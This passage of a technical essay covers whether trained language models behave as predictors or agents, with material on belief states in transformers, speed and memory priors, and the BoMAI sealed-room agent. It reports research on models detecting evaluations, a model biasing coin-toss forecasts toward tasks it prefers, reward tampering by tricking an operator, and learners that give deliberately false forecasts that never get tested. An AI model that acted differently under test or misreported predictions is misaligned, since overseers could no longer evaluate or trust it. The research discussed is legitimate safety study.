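$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z}\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

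where π₀ is the pre-trained model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Suppose a good answer starts with a probability of 10% and earns a reward of 1, while a bad one starts with 90% and earns 0. With β = 1, the good answer's probability rises to 23%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.96%.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward doesn't determine which permanent prompt the model has acquired, because "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can lead to the same high-scoring answers.

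Developers don't always keep the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for models that reason in many written steps, omits it on the grounds that such a model may need to move far from its starting point. However, in *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first but later reasoned worse as it forgot earlier knowledge. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a small penalty gave the best results on questions about spatial relations in images. Korbak's result doesn't apply to training without a penalty, though a model trained that way might still work much like a predictor.

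*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning in a simplified setting and found that it succeeds only if the pre-trained model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. This result fits the conditioning hypothesis, but it would also be true of many agents, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model tries.

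*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, reports more direct evidence on both sides. It proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training mostly selects and refines one, the Assistant. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, much as a pre-trained model would.

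In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks it got, and the model had to continue the user's message at the point where the user reports the result. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained version gave each side about 50%.

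A good predictor of coin tosses would not favour the nicer task. If the model is instead described as predicting stories in which things go the Assistant's way, its forecasts no longer reliably indicate how a user's coin would land. Marks and colleagues conclude that treating all later training as conditioning is somewhat too strong. They also report that their theory seemed to predict behaviour no less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training.

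Hubinger reviewed the original argument in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Pre-training alone had continued to produce predictors even in much larger models, and Hubinger lowered the estimated chance that it would cause a catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger was more worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. A small amount of it probably selects a character that the pre-trained model could already simulate, but enough of it might create a coherent agent with long-term goals. Hubinger thought developers were still mostly using the smaller amount.

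A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* doubted that long tasks would outweigh everything a model has learned from human writing. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a response to Marks and colleagues, is less optimistic. It points out that a reasoning model can improve by getting better at generating several answers and choosing among them, a skill that belongs to no particular character. It also argues that a model far more capable than any person would have to go beyond every character in its training data.

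Choosing a safer prompt or labelling the data honestly would offer little protection against models that have become agents of this kind. Those methods work by changing which source the model infers for a text, but an agent could infer the source correctly and still write whatever serves its goal.

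## What trained models infer about the source of their data

Hubinger's group thought that only inspecting a network's internals could give real confidence about which kind of predictor it is. Inspection is easiest when researchers have built the data source themselves, because they can compare what they find in the network with the actual source.

### Hidden states in small transformers

A *hidden Markov model* is a simple artificial source. It moves among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move, and an observer sees only the symbols. One example endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, so it has three hidden states, one for each thing that can come next. Somebody who starts reading in the middle doesn't know the state but can give each one a probability. The list of these probabilities is the observer's *belief state*, η. When a symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief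 state:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here T^(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second and emitting x. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Bits read so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next bit is 0 | Chance that the bit after it is 0 |
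|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next bit but very different forecasts for the one after it. A belief state therefore contains more than the next forecast, which is all a language model is trained to produce. A transformer can also use the whole text at every step, so it wasn't obvious that it would represent belief states.

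In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues found that small transformers represent belief states in their activations (the numbers inside a network as it reads). They trained the networks on data from hidden Markov models, then looked for a linear formula that converts the activations into the correct belief state. For one source, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the formula recovered this fractal from 64 activations. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It was also present in data that the researchers had not used to fit the formula, and it disappeared when they shuffled the belief states.

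A second source had 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol forecasts. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly matched distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). These sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and the experiments didn't show how the network updates its belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, builds up the belief states.

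Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same stream, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the smallest one. That model distinguishes two histories only if they lead to different predictions for some later part of the stream. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a network to distinguish a webcam's feed from a simulation that matches it forever.

Most real sources have several hidden facts at once, such as the weather, the traffic and the tilt of the camera in a webcam's feed. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10. When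 the researchers made the processes depend on each other, the networks still tracked them separately early in training, although this made their predictions worse. So training is biased toward some descriptions, and this bias may not match the Solomonoff prior's bias toward short programs.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to records of two agents that respond to each other. Transformers trained on such records formed a separate belief state for each agent.

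### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden state to generated text, because nobody can write down the hidden states behind English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. After about 20 tokens, the nudge moved to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone.

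A linear formula applied to the new model's activations picked the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal observer who knew the writer model and the rules for switching scored 76.2%. The tokens gave even this observer little evidence. Each carried about 0.07 to 0.14 bits, so 20 tokens gave between 1.4 and 2.9 bits, less than the three bits needed to pick one direction out of eight.

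For comparison, Jerpelea trained a second model on documents in which the nudge jumped to any of the other seven directions. The second model scored 52% on the original documents. It did as well as the first model before a document's first switch, where knowing the switching rule can't help, but worse overall. The first model had therefore learned something about how its source changes, though most of its accuracy came from recognising how each direction affects the words.

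### Inferring a new source from a prompt

In these experiments, the network learned about one source from thousands of training documents. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave already trained language models a source that was probably not in their training data. Six open models read 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. To predict well, a model had to infer both which process was producing the letters and what state that process was in.

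The forecasts of Qwen3.5-9B, the main example, improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Across the six models, linear formulas recovered the belief states from activations late in the text with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state represented in the activations with a different one for the last ten letters moved the forecasts towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't move them towards that target. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it indicates that the models use the representation.

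Some doubts remain. The belief state includes the next-letter forecast, so the intervention may have worked through the forecast alone. Letters with no long-range pattern also gave surprisingly high R² values for most kinds of process. The researchers had chosen processes that the models predict well, and even so, Qwen3.5-9B's final forecasts were typically only as accurate as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters.

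The processes were new to the models, but all 40 were simple machines that emit two or three different letters. Choosing among such machines is far easier than searching over every computable source.

### Networks trained on random programs

One way to push a network towards that wider search is to train it on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, explain why this could work. The forecasts with the lowest average loss on such data are those of a Bayesian who weighs every program that could have produced the sequence. With limits on the programs, the weights come from a computable version of the Solomonoff prior:

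$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^{s}(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Programs can have at most L bits and run for at most s steps, and their output stops at n symbols. As all three limits grow, this sum approaches M(x).

The researchers used programs written in a language with seven instructions, and let each one run for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. They also trained networks on a simpler family of sources for which an ideal predictor is known. On these sources, the largest transformers and the largest LSTMs (an older kind of network) matched that predictor.

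Nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose benchmark, the loss of a predictor that gives each sequence only the prior weight of the program that produced it. The full prior also adds the weights of all the other programs that print the same sequence, which makes it less surprising that the networks beat this benchmark. Larger networks did better, and transformers trained on program output became slightly more accurate on separate tasks such as reversing strings. But transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

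The limit of 1,000 steps also excludes programs that simulate a world, run until life evolves and read data from a computer there, because they would need vastly more steps. This training therefore gives a network no reason to assign such programs weight.

Later work has mostly used random programs as a source of training data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) passes random data through random computations and shows theoretically that repeating this approximates the Solomonoff prior in the limit. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) has a generator search for programs and trains a learner on the bytes those programs print.

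A trained network will only ever come close to the ideal average, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what a small gap can cost. Let w be the prior weight of the true source, and let η be the network's extra loss in bits over a whole sequence, averaged over all sources by their weights. The network's total expected squared error on the true source is then at most about

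$$1.10\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

With η at only a thousandth of a bit, the two terms are:

| Prior weight of the true source | First term (present even for the ideal) | Second term (from the gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 11 | 1.1 |
| 2^(−20) | 22 | 1,150 |
| 2^(−40) | 44 | 1.2 billion |

These are upper limits, but Li and Teng prove that the error can be that large, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many sources. Their proof uses a predictor that is ideal except after one rare opening, where it guesses at random for a while. If the opening has probability q, each guess adds at most q bits to the average loss. If q is one in a trillion, a thousand random guesses add no more than a billionth of a bit. Averaged over sources, by contrast, the extra error stays about as small as η.

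Good average performance is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles improbable prompts, the kind that worried Hubinger's group. Training loss would be nearly the same whether a network had dropped every hypothesis about simulators or kept some that matter only after such prompts.

### The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) presents two theorems, one about training and one about prediction, and uses them to explain why language models learn from examples in a prompt and improve with size.

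The first theorem starts from the fact that a good predictor can compress text. A token to which a model gives probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to store, so accurate forecasts produce a small file. A program that contains the file can use the model to recover the text x, then continue it from a random seed s. Wan and Mei add up the weights of these programs for all seeds:

$$\overline{M}(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}2^{-\ell(\bar f(x,s))}$$

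where $\bar f(x,s)$ is the program for seed s. Every program in this sum prints a string that begins with x, so the sum can't exceed the Solomonoff prior M(x). Training that lowers the loss on x makes the file smaller and brings the sum closer to M(x).

This is a valid lower bound, but any file compressor provides one too, and a better compressor provides a higher one. The theorem doesn't show how close a trained model gets. Wan and Mei also build the model into the reference machine, so the programs don't have to include its parameters. The smallest models in their experiments have about three billion parameters, which at 16 bits each would add about 48 billion bits to every program. The result therefore applies to the prior defined by a machine that already contains the trained model.

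For the second theorem, Wan and Mei calculate that, after t tokens, the next-token forecast derived from $\overline{M}$ is roughly the language model's own forecast multiplied by t²/(4(t + 1)²). This factor is the same for every token, so it cancels when one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. But Wan and Mei built $\overline{M}$ from the model's forecasts, so the calculation would be expected to return them. To reach Solomonoff induction, one also has to assume that the ratio of two values of $\overline{M}$ is close to the ratio of the corresponding values of M. Lower bounds on two numbers don't guarantee this. For example, the same algebra works for a model that always assigns a probability of 50% to the next bit being zero, but after a million zeros Solomonoff induction assigns a probability close to 1 to another zero.

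A trained model that closely resembles Solomonoff induction might still lack its guarantees. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties.

Wan and Mei's experiments test a practical suggestion rather than the theorems. They asked four models to classify text messages, emotions or news articles, with ten worked examples in each prompt. They chose either examples whose correct answers the model had given a low probability or examples whose correct answers it had given a high probability. Accuracy was higher with the low-probability examples in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 13.5 percentage points. This may be useful, but it doesn't show that the models weigh programs by length, because many theories of learning would predict that difficult examples teach more than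 easy ones.

### Telling a test from real use

Tests of language models are the closest thing in practice to a simulated stream. Testers write conversations or build imitation workplaces that are meant to look like real use. A model that can distinguish these tests from real use has inferred something about who produced its input and why. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

Researchers usually measure whether a model can recognize a test by showing it a transcript and asking whether the transcript came from one. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in that study were 0.83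 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model working as an agent.

Li and colleagues updated the method with newer tests and a wider range of real conversations and coding sessions. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older ones, so later models may well score higher. The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly.

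Ratings of how test-like a transcript seemed also depended on who wrote it. Every model rated real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than sessions by other models. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings of real sessions, mainly because of the writer's style rather than what users had asked for. The models therefore used clues about authorship to judge where a text came from, though they may not have identified the author. The small test in which text-davinci-002 sorted newspaper articles into real and fake remains weak evidence about dates.

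A score of 0.89 leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single conversation. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests, which is roughly what such a score allows. If half of all conversations are tests, a flagged conversation has an 80% chance of being one. If only one in 1,000 is a test, the chance is 0.4%. As with the camera and its imitation, the answer depends heavily on the prior odds.

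Some of models' apparent ability to tell tests from real requests is only recognition of format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, of which 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, because it had mostly learned what exam questions look like.

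Models seem to start distinguishing test prompts from real ones during pre-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear formulas could already separate the two in the activations of pre-trained models, and separated them much better after the models were trained on example answers. Nayan and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions improved detection more than making them larger did. In their experiments, the activations still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly after rewording had pushed the accuracy of the models' answers below chance. As with the predictor in the vault, a model can give a wrong answer even when the information is present inside the network.

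Leading models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the rate of such mentions rising from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention the possibility less than 1% of the time, but this low rate is weak evidence that they don't represent it.

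These studies all test inference between kinds of source that exist on Earth and that appear, or are described, in the training data. A fixed-camera predictor would need to make the same distinction, so success at it is not evidence that a model is a general inductor. The studies also don't measure whether a model changes its prediction of a text because simulators in another world might have produced it. A model can write fluently about such simulators because people have written about them, without giving them any weight when it predicts a recipe.

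The studies measure behaviour, which is not related in a simple way to the source a model infers. When Nayan and colleagues described a task to one model as hypothetical instead of real, firm refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. Across 35 models, telling the model that a harmful request was real lowered compliance by 5.8 percentage points on average, and telling it that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance by 4.8. The two statements should have had opposite effects if these models had simply behaved well under observation and badly otherwise.

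## Priors that penalise computation time or memory

Programs in the Solomonoff prior can run for any length of time without losing weight, unlike the random programs that researchers used to train networks. Other priors penalise computation time or memory, either to make prediction computable or to change which hypotheses about the source of observations receive the most weight.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

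The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the speed prior in 2002. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, bases it on the assumption that a machine with limited resources computes the data. Data that take a long time to compute should then be rare. Specifically, the strings that no program can compute within t steps should have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t.

As in the Solomonoff prior, coin tosses fill the program tape, but further tosses decide how long the program may run. Whenever the program uses up its time budget, a toss either doubles the budget or ends the run. Reading a new bit of the program halves the budget. Each bit therefore costs two tosses, one to set its value and one to restore the budget. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the probability of a string x is then, up to a constant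 factor,

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum runs over programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. They also introduce a variant that charges for each bit only once, with 2^(−ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−2ℓ(p)).

Suppose a 10-bit program takes 2^30 steps (about a billion) to print some data, and a 15-bit program takes 2^10.

| Prior | Short, slow program | Longer, fast program | Odds |
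|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−10) | 2^(−15) | 32 to 1 for the slow one |
| Schmidhuber | 2^(−50) | 2^(−40) | 1,024 to 1 for the fast one |
| Variant | 2^(−40) | 2^(−25) | 32,768 to 1 for the fast one |

Making a program one bit longer increases its weight under Schmidhuber's prior if the change makes the program more than four times as fast, and under the variant if it makes the program more than twice as fast.

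With a penalty on computation time, the relative odds of two programs that print the same footage can change as the data grows. If one needs n steps to print n bits and the other needs n², the odds shift towards the first by a factor of n, which is about 20 bits after a million bits of data. If the second program always takes a thousand times as long as the first, its extra penalty stays fixed at about 10 bits.

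The penalty is mild because it grows only with the logarithm of the time. A program that takes 10^120 steps to simulate our universe and print a webcam's file is penalised 399 bits, less than the data in 17 uncompressed pixels. A cruder, faster program could start with that advantage and lose it after predicting a few frames badly. If simulators in another universe needed 10^30 times as many steps to produce the same file, their program's penalty would be 100 bits larger. This counts against Christiano's argument, but the extra penalty could easily be smaller than the other differences in length that he and Cohen disputed.

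On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber applies the speed prior to physics by assuming that the program that computes our universe was drawn from it, or from a prior that it dominates. Whether slowness is evidence against a hypothesis depends on this assumption. If no machine computes our universe, the time a Turing machine would take to imitate a street is not evidence about whether the street is real.

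### What speed priors can predict

For a deterministic source, the bound on total error has almost the same proof as before. If a k-bit program prints the first n bits of the stream in t steps, the variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−k)/t. The total shortfall in its probabilities is therefore at most

$$k\ln 2+\ln t$$

For a million-bit program that takes n² steps, this is 693,000 plus 2 ln n. After a trillion bits of data, the second term is only 55. But if the program takes 2^n steps, the second term grows in proportion to n, so the bound allows errors at a constant rate forever.

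For sources with randomness in them, Filan and colleagues compare the variant with a predictor that uses the true distribution. Let L be the true predictor's expected number of errors in n steps. The variant's expected number of additional errors is at most

$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

where D_n grows no faster than a multiple of log n. The result covers sources whose probabilities a computer can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. For the Solomonoff prior, the same inequality holds for every computable source, with a D_n that never exceeds a fixed limit. So the variant loses the guarantee for slow sources and the assurance that errors on a deterministic stream will eventually stop.

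Schmidhuber's own prior has a weaker guarantee. Predictions based on it have only about log n errors on a deterministic stream of length n that a program can compute in polynomial time, but nobody has proved a useful bound for random streams. The obstacle is that the prior penalises program length twice. A program has to contain the random bits in a stream, so a stream of n coin tosses gets a penalty of about 2n bits when it should get n. Schmidhuber can reply that the universe is deterministic and the noise in a webcam's pixels only looks random.

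In return, both priors are computable. A computer can approximate Schmidhuber's prior as closely as desired in time exponential in the length of the data, while the known method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, Putnam's construction would give a quickly computable stream on which its predictor always guesses wrong, and the bounds rule out such a stream.

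### A memory penalty in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a penalty on memory to control what an agent concludes about the source of its reward. The agent, BoMAI, works in the sealed room that Cohen later cited as a possible exception to the argument about reward. The operator reads the agent's text and types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, so any effect it had outside the room would come too late to increase that reward.

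The agent still has to learn this, and it could instead conclude that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. BoMAI might then have an incentive to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the data, as with the box and camera hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues separate the two by changing the machine that runs the world models. During an episode, the machine can read actions and write observations and rewards, but its working memory is limited to ℓ cells. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't write any output. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

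$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

An accurate model can pause its simulation of the outside world during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory use is not penalised. If a model instead makes this episode's reward depend on the outside effects of the agent's words, it has to compute those effects before it outputs the reward, which should take extra memory cells. Suppose the first model needs 1,000 cells and the second 1,020. The penalty then favours the first by about a million to 1 if β is one half, and by 10^60 to 1 if β is one thousandth.

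The researchers call a model *benign* if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Their theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\big(\text{after some episode, the leading model is always benign}\big)=1$$

where the leading model is the one with the highest probability given the data, which BoMAI uses for planning. The proof has three steps:

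1. After enough episodes, the leading model predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour almost perfectly.
2. With a small enough β, the leading model probably uses no more memory than the true model.
3. By assumption, every model that is this accurate but not benign uses more memory than the true model. The leading model must therefore be benign.

A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. The theorem requires the true world to be among the models.

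### How the memory assumption could fail

There is little evidence for the third step. For ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues compared the size of each task with the width of the smallest neural network that performed above the median. Larger tasks generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum to 1,600 for a walking robot. But two versions of the walking task with the same number of variables needed 400 and 1,600 units. The comparison is also between different tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside world to the same room. The researchers say they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

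The assumption could fail if a model uses less memory than the true model to represent the room. In the theorem, accuracy means accuracy about the actions the agent actually takes, but the true model must also cover the actions it doesn't take. A rival model could leave out how the operator would respond to sentences that BoMAI never displays, and use the saved cells for a rough model of the outside world. This might take only a few cells, because the rival could use the unlimited memory between episodes to compute which texts would lead someone to change the computer's memory, then carry a short list of them into the next episode.

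The original penalty ignores information that a machine can store in its internal states. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) therefore adds log₂ of the number of states to ℓ, since doubling the states is equivalent to adding one cell.

Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. A smaller β makes a benign outcome more likely but also reduces the true model's prior weight, so crude models may remain the most probable for longer. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it can form elaborate plans for the outside world, but they argue for this only informally.

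In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's 2019 forum post about an earlier version, a critic questioned whether a result about the agent's behaviour in the limit needed special treatment of memory. The critic argued that each act of tampering tests the hypothesis that tampering is rewarded, so a false hypothesis can lead the agent to tamper only finitely many times. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on the agent trying dangerous actions first. That is a good reason to keep the penalty, because a single attempt could cause the harm.

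### Time limits that exclude our universe

The version of BoMAI in Cohen's post penalised time much more harshly than a speed prior does. Each step of computation multiplied a model's weight by β. If β were 0.999 and an accurate simulation of an episode took 10^15 steps, the penalty would be about 1.4 trillion bits.

Christiano pointed out that a model could avoid the penalty, because the prior counted the computation used to run a model but not the computation used to produce its description. A short program could compute the correct response to every possible series of actions over the first N episodes and store the answers in a table, and the resulting model would only have to look them up. The program needs extra bits to specify N, but an enormous N can have a short description, so the penalty would have no effect for an extremely long time. Cohen accepted the objection, changed the prior,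 and later replaced it with the memory penalty.

Another objection was that an accurate simulation of real physics might be too slow to become the leading model. Known methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer generally take exponential time. The leading model might then be a program containing an alien intelligence that predicts the operator efficiently without simulating the operator's atoms. Cohen had offered prizes for good comments, and Wei Dai won the largest, $120, for pointing out that accurate alien predictors could have short descriptions. Cohen answered that the theorems require only that an accurate simulation take a bounded time per episode, however long that is. The result about the limit therefore still holds, but the theorems don't determine which model leads before then. Cohen also noted that BoMAI acts on one leading model, so groups of simulators in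 different models can't combine their weights as they could in Solomonoff induction.

The same issue came up in 2025 in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One commenter preferred to reason about *cut-off induction*, which uses only programs of up to N bits and runs each for at most T steps. It is computable, and its total loss is at most that of any program within the limits plus that program's description length.

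A critic replied that simulating our universe takes far too much computation, so any realistic time limit removes it from the hypotheses. The remaining programs are whatever fast ones happen to predict well, and they can't be scientific theories in the usual sense. The best of them might be another learning algorithm, with a prior that nobody chose.

The defender was content with this because scientists also predict with approximations, and outside particle physics most of their work is finding better ones. The critic answered that we don't count the approximations when we judge a theory. For example, we compare evolution with its rivals by how simple the theories are, not by how simple the methods are that biologists use to work out their consequences. The defender's answer is enough if we only want to predict the next frame. It is less helpful if we want to know where the frames come from,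 because a fast approximation may contain nothing that corresponds to a camera.

A learning program can be shorter than the approximation it finds, because it gets the approximation from the data. The defender assumed it would be longer, and so also doubted that a learner would lead. Suppose the best approximation takes 50,000 bits to write directly and a learner takes 2,000. The learner also loses bits while it discovers the approximation. If its prior gives the approximation a weight of 2^(−45,000), its total is at most 47,000 bits, and it beats the direct program. If its prior agrees with the reference machine's, the total can reach 52,000, and the direct program may win. So learners can lead, but only if they finish their search within the time limit and their priors suit our world better than the reference machine's does.

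### Rare errors at chosen moments

The defender relied on the error bound to ensure that such learners predict accurately. The critic answered that a learner with goals of its own could stay well within the bound by predicting almost perfectly and making false forecasts only when they matter. The critic offered about $400 for an explanation of how the bounds could rule this out. The defender restated the bound and offered to discuss it on a call, but didn't explain how it would exclude such a learner.

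Suppose the best honest program within the limits is 10,000 bits long, and programs about to give a false forecast hold 99.9% of the weight. The predictor loses about 10 bits when the true data arrive. The bound therefore allows about a thousand such failures, at any time, but it doesn't show that dishonest learners would ever hold that much weight.

A learner loses no weight for a false forecast that is never tested. Suppose a company asks what would follow from each of two plans, and a learner falsely predicts that the better plan would end in disaster. The company chooses the other plan, so no data arrive to contradict the forecast. The learner can do the same thing the next time the company asks.

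## Hypotheses that describe the predictor as part of the world

Cut-off induction considers only programs that finish within a time limit. A predictor that runs all of those programs takes longer than any one of them, and simulating a world that contains the predictor takes longer still. No program within the limit can therefore generate a world that contains the predictor. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) points out that the predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

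Removing the time limit doesn't help, because no computable world contains a machine that carries out Solomonoff induction. Wyeth describes the same problem in remarking that the prior doesn't expect to run on a computer.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use the name *naturalized induction* for the problem of describing an ideal predictor that is part of the world it predicts. Soares says a precise statement of the problem would need a set of worlds on which to judge the predictor, a way to score it, and a definition of which possible worlds count as simple. Solomonoff's method can be judged on every computable stream, but a predictor inside the world should be judged only on worlds that contain it, and nobody has a settled definition of what it means for a world to contain a given program. It is also unclear how to score a predictor that builds new sensors or makes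 its surroundings easier to predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that the predictor's model has to fit inside the world it models, so it can't describe that world in every detail.

### A machine that sees coloured tiles

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, imagines a program called Cai that receives a sequence of colours, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta:

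CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai starts by assuming that the world is a grid of nine tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey and changes according to fixed laws. Cai is the black tile in the middle and can sense only the four tiles that share an edge with it. Each group of four colours then describes the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

Cai needs a bridge rule to compare the laws, which are about white, black and grey, with the data, which are cyan, yellow and magenta. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit the sequence. The lengths in the table are invented.

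| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge rule | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Laws | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with several exceptions | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
| Length of bridge rule | 10 bits | 15 bits |
| Length of laws | 60 bits | 45 bits |
| Total | 70 bits | 60 bits |

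With these lengths, B has 1,024 times the weight of A, because its odd bridge rule adds less length than its simpler laws save. The two hypotheses place different shades on the tiles and predict different colours later, so Cai's view of the physical world depends on how heavily its prior penalizes complicated bridge rules. If the penalty is too small, Cai could conclude that the universe is a single apricot and that a separate rule connects each of its atoms to some experience. If it is too large, Cai would conclude that the world is made of objects exactly like its own sensations.

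So far this is the same trade-off as between universe programs and observer programs. Bensinger then asks how Cai could connect its data to its own hardware. One featureless tile can't carry out Cai's calculations, so either something outside the grid runs Cai or the tiles have smaller parts. An AI in our world could look at its own transistors through a microscope and see that each has a positive or negative voltage. If it could also decode its visual field into ones and zeros, it would need only one more bit to specify whether a positive voltage stands for 1 or 0.

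Programmers could write the bridge rule into the AI, but Bensinger advises against this because the programmers aren't certain of the rule themselves, and the hardware may change. A 2014 follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, considers dropping such rules. It argues that data and hypotheses have different roles in any predictor that learns, so something has to connect them. Bensinger knew of only one possible way to avoid this, Dai's updateless decision theory, which has no hypotheses that need updating.

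### Whether Solomonoff induction can represent damage and death

Solomonoff induction can handle damage to a sensor, because a program can generate a world in which a stone cracks the webcam's lens, and print blurred frames from then on.

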